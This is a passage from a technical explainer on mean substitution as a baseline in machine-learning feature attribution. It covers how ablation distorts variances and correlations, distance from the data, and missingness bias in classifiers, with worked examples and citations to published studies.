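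| 1 if *x* > 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |

The approximation's error grows with the feature's spread. If the standard deviation in the exponential example doubles to 2, the formula gives a gap of 2, but the true gap is 6.39.

The fourth model in the table is a ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, whose output stays at zero until the input reaches some level and then rises in a straight line. It has no curvature except at the bend, so the formula gives an error of zero. The same is true of a network of ReLUs, and of decision trees, whose outputs are flat between jumps. For these models it is better to check directly, by replacing the feature with a few hundred of its values from the data, averaging the outputs and comparing the result with the output at the mean.

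Removing every feature at once tests the linearity step on its own, because no kept features remain to carry information about the removed ones. An accurate classifier's predictions, averaged over a balanced set of photographs from 1,000 classes, give each class a probability of about 0.1%. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an image made entirely of baseline values should likewise favour no class. But for most of the baselines the paper checked, the model confidently predicted particular classes.

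### Thresholds and gaps in the data

The last model in the table outputs 1 when the feature exceeds 0.1, and it shows how much a local score can depend on where the mean falls. The model outputs 0 at the mean but 1 for 46% of cases. Mean substitution gives a case at *x* = 1 a score of 1 and a case at *x* = −1 a score of 0, while marginal sampling gives them 0.54 and −0.46.

Now suppose the threshold moves from 0.1 to −0.1. The average output rises only to 0.54, but the output at the mean rises to 1. The case at *x* = 1 now scores 0 and the case at *x* = −1 scores −1. The new threshold changes the model's output only for the 8% of cases between −0.1 and 0.1, but it lowers the score of every other case by 1.

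A feature whose distribution has two peaks can have a mean where there are no data. Suppose half the nurses in a hospital start work at about 7:00 and half at about 19:00, so the mean starting time is 13:00, when nobody starts. A decision tree predicts 2 medication errors per thousand doses for the early shift and 6 for the late shift. The data don't determine where between the two starting times the tree should split, so its prediction at 13:00 depends on an arbitrary choice of split point.

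| Tree divides the day at | Output at the mean | Early-shift score | Late-shift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| 14:00 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The two trees make the same prediction for every real shift. Marginal sampling uses only starting times that occur, so it gives both trees scores of −2 and 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists being on or near the data as an advantage of the mean, but warns that the mean can be highly atypical. The nurses' mean starting time is six hours from the nearest peak.

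### A feature already at its mean

Even when the mean is an ordinary value, mean substitution can't measure the effect of a feature whose value is already the mean. If the mean floor area is 90 m², ablating floor area for a 90 m² house replaces 90 with 90. The input doesn't change, so the score is zero however the model uses floor area. Shapley values with the mean as the baseline also give the feature a score of zero, because adding it changes nothing, whatever order the features are added in. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) relates this to an ambiguity in any baseline drawn from the possible inputs, since the same number can be a real measurement or a placeholder for a missing one.

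For a linear model, marginal sampling also gives a score of zero at the mean, since Lundberg and Lee's formula for the score is weight × (value − mean). The two methods can differ when the model is nonlinear. Suppose a patient's risk is the square of standardized blood sugar, so both high and low readings are dangerous. A patient with average blood sugar has a risk of 0, while the population's average risk is 1. Mean substitution gives this patient's reading a score of 0, but marginal sampling gives it −1 because the patient's risk is 1 below average.

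Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, demonstrated the blind spot with integrated gradients. This method moves the input in a straight line from the baseline to the actual case, averages the model's slope in each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's distance from the baseline. A feature at its baseline therefore scores zero. In their thought experiment, a patient's blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but it gets no importance when the baseline is also 0. They found the same effect in an image classifier, where the black parts of an object received no importance with a black baseline, and pixels matching other baseline colours received none with those baselines.

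These demonstrations use fixed values other than the mean, but the arithmetic is the same. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* that zero is the mean once the features are standardized. They also describe a "zero-baseline insensitivity problem" for yes-or-no features: with a baseline of 0, the absence of something can never receive a score. Substituting the mean on the original 0-or-1 scale avoids this problem. If 30% of homes have a garage, the mean is 0.3, which differs from both the 1 for having a garage and the 0 for lacking one.

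For time series, Ozyegen and colleagues replaced values with local and global means rather than zero, because under zero replacement a value of zero would appear to contribute nothing. Mean replacement has the same problem when a value equals the mean. Their electricity data include the month as a feature, and most of the 168-hour windows fall within one month. In those windows, the local mean equals the actual value, so the month scores zero throughout. The household's identity number stays the same for the whole series, so it scores zero with either mean.

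Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, demonstrate this with the mean itself in the Lorenz-63 system, whose equations are known. The system is a simplified model of a convecting fluid. Its state has three variables, *x*, *y* and *z*, and traces a path around two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings. Between the lobes, a small change in *x* or *y* can send the path into the other lobe.

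The researchers trained a neural network to forecast the state a short time ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance on test data. The network's slopes were steepest between the lobes, as the physics requires. But integrated gradients with the mean state as the baseline gave all three variables little importance around the centre. A forecaster relying on those scores would see little sign that the forecast was most sensitive to small changes in the state there.

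### Departure from the typical

Higgs and colleagues say that a variable near its mean "rightly" receives little attribution when the question is why a prediction differs from the prediction at the mean. They also warn that the mean may be a state the system never reaches. Sturmfels and colleagues similarly concede that a baseline stands for a missing feature, and that nobody wants an explanation to highlight missing features.

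On this reading, the score measures how far a case departs from the typical, which is often what people want to know. Higgs and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamalakis and co-workers with a network that predicts global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, the scores showed which regions made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and midlatitude oceans. A region that hadn't warmed should score zero here. With a baseline of 0 °C, the scores showed which regions made the prediction 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C, and they were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics.

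Comparing a feature with its typical value is the wrong way to find out what would change the prediction, or whether the model uses the feature at all. A doctor may want to know that a patient's low risk depends on a normal blood sugar reading, because the reading could change by the next visit. An auditor who checks one applicant with an average income could wrongly conclude that the model ignores income. The global score makes this mistake less likely, because it also includes applicants whose incomes are far from average.

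Changing the baseline doesn't stop variables that match it from scoring zero. Higgs and colleagues repeated their calculation with an extreme state at the edge of the left lobe as the baseline, and a variable scored zero when it matched its value in that state instead. Sturmfels and colleagues considered the maximum distance baseline, which uses the valid image farthest from the one under study. This avoids a match but depends so heavily on the original image that it no longer represents missing information.

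Izzo and colleagues proposed a neutral baseline, an input for which the model's output equals the decision threshold. If a loan model approves applicants whose predicted default probability is below 0.5, the scores then explain why an applicant's prediction is above or below 0.5. To find this baseline for a single-layer network, their algorithm starts with every feature at whichever end of its range gives the lower output. It then moves all the features through their percentiles together until the output reaches the threshold.

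In tests on synthetic data and credit card defaults, only the neutral baseline brought the model's absolute log odds steadily down to zero as features were removed. This is nearly true by design, because the baseline is chosen to give a probability of 0.5, which has log odds of zero. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. In a single-layer network, a feature that equals its neutral value still scores zero.

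Averaging over many baselines drawn from the data is a better remedy. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a single random baseline misses the parts of the input it happens to match, but this problem fades as the number of draws grows. For a curved model, the average can give a nonzero score to a feature at its mean, as marginal sampling did for the patient with ordinary blood sugar. This requires many more runs of the model.

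Tests on real data don't show that the blind spot ruins scores in general. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* compared baselines on five tabular datasets, including spam emails and smartphone-style motion signals, and no baseline was best on all of them.

The expectation baseline, which uses a sample of training cases, generally did well, while the maximum distance baseline often struggled to beat a random one. The researchers replaced the highest-scoring features with noise and measured the loss of accuracy over whole test sets, so a few misleading scores near the mean would hardly affect the measured loss.

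A test that itself uses mean substitution can't detect the blind spot. Picard and colleagues studied the deletion test, which replaces features in order of importance and gives better scores to rankings that make the output fall quickly. They proved that, for a linear model, the best methods depend on the replacement. Integrated gradients is among the best when the test sets features to zero, and the plain slope is best when the test adds uniform noise. By the same reasoning, weight × (value − mean) should do well when the test sets features to their means. Replacing a feature that is already at its mean leaves the output unchanged, so a method does better on this test if it gives that feature a score of zero and ranks it below every feature whose replacement lowers the output.

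## How mean substitution changes variances, covariances and distance from the data

When an analyst replaces many of a feature's values with its mean, the feature varies less across the dataset, and its relationships with other features and with the outcome weaken. The size of each change depends on which values the analyst replaces and how many.

### Replacing a whole column

To compute a global score, the analyst replaces every value in a feature's column with the column's mean. The mean stays the same, but the variance falls to zero because every value now equals the mean. The column's covariance with every other column also falls to zero, because each product of deviations now has zero as a factor.

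In the table of four houses from the first section, floor area has a variance of 500, a covariance of 100 with age and a covariance of 900 with the actual price. Setting every area to the mean, 90 m², reduces all three to zero. Age keeps its variance of 250 and its covariance of −50 with price. The correlation between area and price was 0.93 and is now undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Any other constant would also reduce the variance and covariances to zero, but it would change the column's mean.

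### Replacing values at random

An analyst can also replace only some of the values, for example by giving each entry in the table a probability *p*, the ablation rate, of being replaced. In *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation*, Liu, Najmi and Sundararajan (2020) derive the statistics of such data to find out what a linear regression learns from it.

Let *D* be 1 if the analyst keeps a value and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be the feature's mean. The new value is

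*m* + *D* × (*X* − *m*),

so its deviation from the mean is the old deviation times *D*. Since *D* averages 1 − *p* and *D*² is the same as *D*, the average squared deviation shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p*. The product of two features' deviations survives only if the analyst keeps both values, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)². The analyst never replaces the response, the outcome that the model predicts, so a feature's covariance with it shrinks by 1 − *p* only. Dividing the covariances by the new standard deviations gives the correlations.

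| Statistic | Multiplied by | Factor at *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a feature | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of a feature | 1 − *p* | 0.5 |
| Covariance of two features | (1 − *p*)² | 0.25 |
| Covariance of a feature and the response | 1 − *p* | 0.5 |
| Correlation of two features | 1 − *p* | 0.5 |
| Correlation of a feature and the response | √(1 − *p*) | 0.71 |

Features therefore lose their correlations with each other faster than their correlations with the response. At an ablation rate of 0.9, a correlation of 0.9 between floor area and room count falls to 0.09, while a correlation of 0.9 between floor area and price falls only to 0.28.

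At *p* = 0.5, mean substitution lowers the variance by setting half the floor areas to the mean, 90 m², and leaves the other half as spread out as before.

These factors hold only if the entries are chosen independently of their values. An ablation curve violates this condition because the analyst replaces the highest-scoring features first, and in a linear model those tend to be the values farthest from the mean. Suppose the analyst replaces the floor areas of the two houses with the largest absolute scores, 60 and 120 m², out of the four. The variance then falls from 500 to 50, whereas replacing two at random would leave 250 on average.

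### Features replaced together

Pavez and Ortega (2019), in *Covariance Matrix Estimation with Non Uniform and Data Dependent Missing Observations*, prove a more general rule for data with gaps. They measure each value as a deviation from its mean and put a zero in each gap, which amounts to mean substitution. If the gaps are unrelated to the data, then

new covariance = old covariance × probability of keeping both values.

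The probability that both features keep their original values is (1 − *p*)² if the analyst replaces them independently and 1 − *p* if the analyst always replaces them together. Replacing them together multiplies their covariance and both variances by 1 − *p*, so their correlation doesn't change. At *p* = 0.5, the covariance of area and age falls from 100 to 50, compared with 25 under independent replacement, and their correlation stays at 0.28.

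The same rule applies when an analyst makes *d* copies of the data, one per feature, replaces a different feature with its mean in each copy, and pools the copies. Each feature keeps its values in *d* − 1 copies, and each pair of features is intact in *d* − 2. Pooling therefore multiplies correlations between features by (*d* − 2)/(*d* − 1), or 8/9 for ten features. With two features the correlation falls to zero, because no copy contains the original values of both.

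Joint replacement is especially useful for one-hot columns, whose covariances make them add up to 1. Replacing the three heating columns from the first section together keeps every row's sum at 1, whereas replacing them independently at *p* = 0.5 makes the row sums vary around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.39.

An analyst who knows the ablation rate *p* can correct the distortion. Lounici (2012), in *High-dimensional covariance matrix estimation with missing observations*, divides the observed variances by 1 − *p*, the probability of keeping a value, and the covariances by (1 − *p*)². This recovers the original variances and covariances on average, but the estimates are noisier. To match the precision of complete data, the analyst needs about 1/(1 − *p*)² times as many cases, or four times as many at *p* = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at *p* = 0.9. Pavez and Ortega's version divides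 by the probability of keeping each pair of values, so it can't recover the covariance of two features that are never both kept in the same case.

### Zeros and random draws

Replacing values with zero instead of the mean adds a term to the variance:

new variance = (1 − *p*) × variance + *p*(1 − *p*) × mean².

The extra term comes from the gap between the zeros and the kept values, which lie around the mean. For any other baseline *c*, (mean − *c*)² replaces the squared mean, so the term vanishes only when *c* is the mean. The term is large here because the mean floor area is 90 m². At *p* = 0.5, mean substitution would halve the variance from 500 to 250. Substituting zeros adds 0.25 × 8,100 = 2,025 to that, which raises the variance to 2,275.

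When the analyst replaces features independently, zero-filling shrinks their covariances by the same factors as mean substitution. But if the analyst sets two features to zero in the same rows, their covariance gains a term of *p*(1 − *p*) times the product of their means. For area and age at *p* = 0.5, the covariance becomes 50 + 0.25 × 90 × 40 = 950, and the correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.87. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the houses with both values set to zero.

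Liu and colleagues also analyse inverted dropout, a common training technique that sets each input to zero with probability *p* and divides the kept ones by 1 − *p*. The division restores the means and the covariances between inputs, but each input's variance grows by *p*/(1 − *p*) × (variance + mean²). At *p* = 0.5, a 120 m² house appears in the data as either 0 or 240 m².

Random draws from the feature's own values, as in marginal sampling, preserve its mean and variance but not its relationships with other variables, since a value drawn from another house doesn't depend on this house's age or price. *Robust covariance estimation with missing values and cell-wise contamination* (2023) derives the formula for entries replaced by independent noise. It has the same factor of (1 − *p*)² for covariances, plus a variance term from the noise. If the noise has the same variance as the original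 feature, that term exactly offsets the lost variance.

The next table compares the four methods on the houses, with independent replacement at *p* = 0.5. The figures are what a very large number of randomly altered copies would give.

| Statistic | Original | Mean | Zero | Inverted dropout | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean area | 90 | 90 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| Variance of area | 500 | 250 | 2,275 | 9,100 | 500 |
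| Covariance of area and age | 100 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Covariance of area and price | 900 | 450 | 450 | 900 | 450 |
| Correlation of area and age | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Correlation of area and price | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Mean substitution preserves correlations better than the other three methods because it reduces the standard deviations along with the covariances. Random draws don't reduce the standard deviations, so correlations shrink by the same proportion as the covariances.

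### Mean imputation in surveys

Survey statisticians described these distortions long before anyone used mean substitution to explain a model. They fill in a respondent's missing answers with estimates, a practice known as imputation. Kalton and Kasprzyk (1982), in *Imputing for Missing Survey Responses*, reviewed several ways of doing so, including mean imputation, which gives everyone who skipped a question the average of those who answered. This creates a spike in the distribution. If *r* of *n* people answered, the variance shrinks by

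(*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1),

which is close to 1 − *p* in a large survey. The question's covariance with a fully answered question shrinks by the same factor, and the correlation shrinks by its square root. If people either answered both questions or skipped both, mean imputation leaves the correlation as it was among those who answered.

Kalton and Kasprzyk also examined random imputation, which copies the answer of a randomly chosen respondent. This method preserves the variance but reduces the covariance as much as mean imputation does. If a person skipped two questions, copying both answers from the same respondent preserves the covariance between the two answers, just as drawing whole rows does in marginal sampling.

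In the 1973 daily air-quality data used in Van Buuren's *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*, 24% of the ozone readings were missing. Mean imputation reduced the standard deviation of ozone from 33 to 28.7 and its correlation with solar radiation from 0.35 to 0.30. Multiplying the original values by the square root of 1 − 0.24, or about 0.87, predicts about 28.8 and 0.305.

Van Buuren then filled the gaps with values predicted from solar radiation, which are conditional means. The correlation rose to 0.39, because the predicted values lie exactly on a line. If *r* is the original correlation with the predicting feature, this method leaves their covariance unchanged and multiplies the variance by 1 − *p*(1 − *r*²), so the new correlation is

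*r* / √(1 − *p*(1 − *r*²)).

For the ozone data, this also gives 0.39. Van Buuren calls the method "probably the most dangerous" of those he describes, because it makes relationships look stronger than they are.

Imputing a feature with its conditional mean preserves only some of its relationships with other features. Kalton and Kasprzyk show that its covariance with a feature that wasn't used in the prediction generally changes. It stays the same only if the two features are unrelated once the predicting feature is known. In its *Statistical Standards*, the US education-statistics agency NCES also warns that imputation weakens correlations between imputed variables to varying degrees, though good auxiliary variables can help.

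Van Buuren advises against mean imputation in general, but his reasons apply only partly to ablation. A survey statistician wants to preserve the relationships that the missing answers would have shown, whereas an analyst who ablates a feature knows its values and wants to remove the information they carry. Ablating at random also avoids a problem common in surveys, where people who skip a question about income may have different incomes from those who answer it.

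### One replaced value

The factor 1 − *p* describes an average over many replacements, and a single replacement can have a very different effect. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, calculate how the covariance of a feature *x* and a response *y* changes when case *i* loses its value of *x* and receives the mean of the remaining cases:

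change in covariance = −(1/*N*) × (*y*ᵢ − mean of *y*) × (*x*ᵢ − replacement value).

*N* is the number of cases. The change is negative if the case is above average on both variables or below average on both, and positive if it is above average on one and below average on the other. Vo and colleagues use this to explain why filling gaps in training data can raise or lower a feature's importance.

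The formula works for any replacement value, including the mean of all the cases, which is available in ablation. Across the four houses, age has a mean of 40 and a covariance of −50 with price. Replacing one age at a time gives the following results.

| House | Age | Price minus mean price | Covariance after setting this age to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −38 | −240 |
| B | 50 | −35 | 37.5 |
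| C | 60 | 4 | −70 |
| D | 30 | 69 | 122.5 |

House A is newer than average but cheap, so it weakens the tendency of newer houses to cost more. Replacing its age with the mean makes the covariance almost five times as large in magnitude. House D is newer than average and expensive, and replacing its age makes the covariance positive. The four results average −37.5, which is (1 − ¼) times the original −50, in line with the general rule. The variance of age falls in all four cases because moving a value to the mean can never increase the spread.

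### Distance from the data

Covariances describe a dataset, but a model receives one input at a time. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a single input is. For one feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For several features, it also accounts for their correlations, so an input whose values are each ordinary can still be far from the data if those values rarely occur together.

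For two standardized features with correlation *r*, the squared distance is

*x*₁² + (*x*₂ − *rx*₁)² / (1 − *r*²).

In the running example, *x*₁ is floor area, *x*₂ is room count and *r* is 0.9. The first term measures how unusual the floor area is. The second is the squared difference between the room count and the count expected for that floor area, 0.9*x*₁, divided by the variance of room count among homes of that size, 0.19.

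For example, a home at (2, 2) is two standard deviations above average on both features. The last column of the table gives the share of real homes at least as far out, assuming the features follow a joint normal distribution.

| Room count | Point | Squared distance | Homes at least as far out |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | (2, 2) | 4.2 | 12% |
| Mean | (2, 0) | 21.1 | 0.003% |
| Conditional mean | (2, 1.8) | 4.0 | 14% |

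Mean substitution turns a fairly large home into one rarer than 1 in 30,000. The point's Euclidean distance from the centre falls from 2.8 to 2, but its Mahalanobis distance grows because the point has left the narrow band in which floor area and room count rise together.

Most homes have less extreme floor areas, so the average effect is smaller. Averaged over the population, the squared distances are as follows.

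| Room count | Average squared distance | At *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional mean | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional sampling | 2 | 2 |
| Mean substitution | 1/(1 − *r*²) | 5.3 |
| Marginal sampling | 2/(1 − *r*²) | 10.5 |

The squared Mahalanobis distance averages 2 for real homes because there are two features. Conditional sampling gives the same average because it produces homes with the same joint distribution as the real ones. Replacing each room count with its conditional mean lowers the average to 1 because every home then has exactly the room count expected for its size.

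When the correlation is below about 0.71, mean substitution leaves the altered homes closer to the centre of the data, on average, than real homes are. At a correlation of 0.99, their average squared distance from the centre is about 50. With more features, the distance depends on how well all the kept features together predict the removed one, so replacing a feature with its mean can produce very unusual inputs even if that feature isn't strongly correlated with any single other feature.

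### Why the mean lies closer than a random draw

Marginal sampling gives twice the average squared distance of mean substitution at any correlation. Randomly drawn room counts average to the mean, but they also vary, and the squared distance rises more and more steeply as the room count moves away from its expected value. Moving from the mean away from the expected value therefore adds more to the squared distance than an equal move toward it removes. By the curvature formula from the previous section, which is exact here, the difference is the variance of the room count divided by 0.19, or 5.3.

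For the home with a floor area of 2, mean substitution gives a squared distance of 21.1, while random draws give 26.3 on average. Yet about half of the draws are closer to the data than the mean is, because the expected room count is 1.8 and any draw between 0 and 3.6 is nearer to 1.8 than 0 is. The other half are mostly negative, which would give a very large home fewer rooms than average.

The gap widens when the analyst replaces many values. The next table shows the average squared distance when the analyst replaces each of the two features independently at a given ablation rate.

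| Ablation rate | Mean substitution | Independent random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 8.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |

With mean substitution, the distance from the data is greatest at an ablation rate of about 0.38, when many homes have one true value and one average value. At higher rates, more homes have both values replaced by averages, which puts them exactly at the centre of the data. With random draws, the distance keeps growing as the rate rises, because two values drawn from different homes match no better than one true value and one random one. When the analyst replaces both values, drawing them from the same home would avoid this mismatch.

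The analyst has to calculate these distances with the variances and covariances of the original data. Altered data have weaker correlations, which would make a large home with an average room count look less unusual than it is. If the analyst has replaced a whole column with its mean, they can't calculate the distances from the altered data, because the formula would divide by a variance of zero.

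### Combinations that never occur

A small Mahalanobis distance doesn't guarantee that an input is possible. The calculation uses only means, variances and covariances, so it doesn't account for gaps or strict rules in the data. For example, the nurses' mean starting time of 13:00 has a distance of zero, although no nurse starts work then.

Combinations of features can have the same problem. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records are women, who have had two pregnancies on average with a variance of 1, and half are men, who have had none. The mean over all patients is one pregnancy, so mean substitution records one pregnancy for every man. Each man's altered record has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3 from the mean, which is also the average for the women's original records, so a check based on this distance would not flag it.

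Marginal sampling gives a larger average distance here too, 6 instead of 3. But half the patients are men, so at least half of the draws for a man are zero, and each of these produces a patient who could exist.

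## How a fixed model's predictions shift when features are replaced by means

A trained model returns a prediction for any record, even an impossible one, such as a man with one pregnancy. When an analyst replaces a feature's values with the mean in every record, the average prediction, the spread of predictions and the share in each class can all change.

Replacing a feature with its mean leaves a linear model's average prediction unchanged. Each replacement changes the output by −weight × (value − mean), and these changes average to zero across the population. The same holds on average when the analyst picks the entries to replace at random.

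Mean substitution does change the spread of the predictions. In the running example, the model adds two standardized features with a correlation of 0.9, so its output has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Setting the room count to its mean of 0 leaves only the floor area, and the variance falls to 1. The table compares other fill values. In its last two rows, one value is drawn for each home.

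| Room count | Average output | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional mean | 0 | 3.61 |
| Random draw from all homes | 0 | 2 |
| Random draw from homes of the same size | 0 | 3.8 |

Mean substitution can also increase the variance of the predictions. The predicted prices of the four houses from the first section have a variance of 1,850. Replacing every area with the mean, 90 m², lowers it to 250, but replacing every age with the mean, 40, raises it to 2,000. The larger houses in that table tend to be older, and age lowers the price, so the true ages cancel part of the effect of area.

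If a threshold turns the output into a decision, a change in the spread of outputs alone can change the class frequencies. Suppose a tax office labels a home "luxury" when the sum of the two features exceeds 3. With true values, 6.2% of homes qualify. When every room count is replaced by the mean, only 0.13% do. The average output is 0 in both cases, but after the replacement the outputs lie closer to 0, so fewer exceed 3.

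### Nonlinear models and default classes

Mean substitution can also change the average output of a nonlinear model. In the earlier model that squares the room count, for example, it removes a term that is never negative, so the average output falls.

Many classifiers return a default class unless the input shows signs of something unusual. Replacing values with the mean tends to remove such signs, so it pushes predictions toward the default. For example, a model might flag a patient as ill if at least one of ten independent blood tests is in the top 10% of results for that test. It flags 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% of patients. If the analyst replaces each result with the test's mean half the time, each test is high in only 5% of cases and the model flags 40% of patients. At an ablation rate of 0.9, it flags 10%. Replacing results with random draws from each test's distribution would keep the figure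 at 65%, because each test would still be high 10% of the time.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this kind of skew in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16 × 16 pixel patches, blacked out some patches and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions shifted toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, and the network seemed to be classifying the squares instead of the rest of the picture.

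The loss of information can't explain all of this, because the predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, the network's predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph. In a separate test on 21,634 photographs of people, blacking out the people often changed which other objects a ResNet predicted.

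The main experiments by Jain and colleagues used black, which is a zero fill, but repeating them with the mean colour of the dataset gave very similar results. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, although a blurred patch still reveals some of what it should hide. A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so the researchers could leave patches out instead of filling them. When they did, its predictions stayed spread over the classes. Even with blacked-out patches, the transformer showed much less bias than the ResNet.

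Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, put a number on the skew. Let *p* be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to a class and *q* the share of ablated inputs that it assigns to the same class. Then

missingness bias = sum over classes of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the shares match. A shift from 50:50 to 72:28 between two classes gives about 0.1, and the blood-test model's drop from 65% to 40% flagged gives 0.13. Jain and colleagues had used entropy, which is highest when predictions are spread evenly over the classes. If the clean predictions are evenly spread, the divergence equals the drop in entropy.

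### Tests on mean-filled tables

Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias on eight medical datasets. For the three image datasets, they blacked out patches and gave the images to a vision transformer. For the two sets of exam questions, they replaced words with "UNKWORDS" and gave the text to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the three tabular datasets, they used mean substitution with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The ablation rate ranged from 0 to 15/16 for images and from 0 to 0.9 for text and tables.

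The next table gives the tabular results, averaged over the ablation rates. Cardiotocography data describe fetal heart rate and contractions.

| Dataset | Mean substitution | Mean substitution, second run | Value left empty | Mean substitution with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet patient records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.003 |

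The first two columns of numbers should match, because Sridhar and colleagues describe the fill as mean imputation both for the unmodified model and for a comparison method that replaces features with more realistic values. But the results differ by up to 0.04, and they don't explain why. The uncorrected bias is therefore best treated as roughly 0.1, a moderate skew similar to the one in the blood-test example.

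Leaving the value empty doubled the bias on the breast cancer data and nearly tripled it on the cardiotocography data. XGBoost accepts missing values and sends them down a default branch at each split. The results were probably poor because training data with no missing values gave XGBoost no basis for choosing a sensible default. Substituting the mean at least sends the case down a branch in each tree that ordinary cases also take.

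For images, the mean colour was not reliably better than black. It lowered the bias on chest X-rays from 0.170 to 0.097 but raised it on breast tissue slides from 0.187 to 0.420.

### A linear correction to the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues argue that the bias is often a superficial fault in the model's outputs, and that an analyst can correct it without changing the model. Their method, MCal, takes the raw class scores *z* that the model gives an ablated input and computes

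corrected scores = *Wz* + *b*,

where *W* is a matrix and *b* a list of constants, one per class. For a two-class model that outputs log odds, this amounts to multiplying the log odds by one number and adding another.

To fit *W* and *b*, the analyst makes ablated copies of many inputs and runs the model on both versions. An optimizer then adjusts *W* and *b* until the corrected predictions for the ablated copies match the model's predictions for the clean inputs as closely as possible. The fit doesn't use the true labels, so the correction preserves the model's mistakes, as it should if the aim is to explain that model. The loss is convex, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a solution worse than the best one. Each fit took at most five seconds.

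The bias grows with the ablation rate, so the researchers recommend fitting a separate correction for each rate. The last column of the table shows the results of this approach. Separate corrections cut the tabular bias by more than 95% in every case and matched or beat retraining the model on ablated data. A single correction for all rates did less well and typically fell short of retraining. With many classes, *W* can overfit because it has so many entries, so a diagonal matrix is safer.

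### Matching class frequencies and faithful scores

Part of this success follows from how the method is fitted. When an optimizer fits constants *b* with this loss, the corrected probabilities, averaged over the fitting data, equal the clean class shares. This match tends to lower the reported bias but doesn't force it to zero, because the bias counts only each input's most likely class. A low bias also doesn't show that individual predictions are right, since a model that picked classes at random in the right proportions, regardless of its input, would have a missingness bias of zero.

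Conversely, the measure can penalize a model for uncertainty that is justified. Among patients with no high result left after half the blood tests are replaced by their means, about 42% originally had one. The best possible prediction for these patients is therefore a 42% chance of a flag, which still makes "healthy" the most likely class. With these probabilities the average prediction is correct, at 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.42 = 0.65, but the model still flags only 40% of patients and the bias stays at 0.13.

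When features are scored by replacing them one at a time, the correction may not matter to an analyst who wants to rank them. Every altered input has the same ablation rate, so the same correction applies to all of them. In a two-class model, it multiplies each altered input's log odds by one number and adds another. As long as the multiplier is positive, this changes the sizes of the scores but not their ranking. The correction can change the ranking when there are more than two classes, or when the explanation method combines inputs with different numbers of replaced features. SHAP does this, and so does LIME, which switches off random sets of features and fits a linear model to the results.

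Sridhar and colleagues tested explanation quality only on the brain scans, with black patches. After correction, the model kept more of its confidence when every patch except those LIME and SHAP ranked highest was black. But the correction is fitted to recover the clean prediction from a partly black image, so it should improve this measure for almost any choice of patches. Removing the top-ranked patches also lowered the model's confidence less than it did before correction. The researchers count this as robustness, although removing important features is usually expected to cause a large drop.

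The researchers also applied the method to an exam question answered by GPT-4o-mini. The word "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of poisoning by one of the drugs in the question, gained importance after correction. They say medical experts still need to check this result, and its faithfulness needs further testing.

A more basic limit is that the correction uses only the model's outputs. If the model gives two ablated inputs the same scores, their corrected scores are also the same, even if the remaining features should have distinguished them. MCal can undo a consistent shift toward "healthy", but it can't recover evidence that the model stopped using when the input contained black patches or unusual combinations of values.

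### Predictions that the training data don't determine

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when a trained model's prediction changes after features are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. They are unconvinced by the common objection that ablation confuses two causes of the change, the loss of information and the strangeness of the input. Training on such inputs would have produced a different model, which might have responded differently.

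Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data about a feature as evidence. On an off-distribution input, the training data may provide little information about what the output should be. The output then depends more on the random starting weights and on the model's prior, meaning the behaviour its architecture and training settings favour before it is trained on any data. Hase and colleagues call the resulting scores "socially misaligned" because they don't convey what people expect them to.

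One example is a language model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To remove the word, an analyst replaces it with a special mask token. Each importance score is then the prediction for the word minus the prediction for the mask. The mask never occurred in the sentiment data, so those data did nothing to determine the second prediction.

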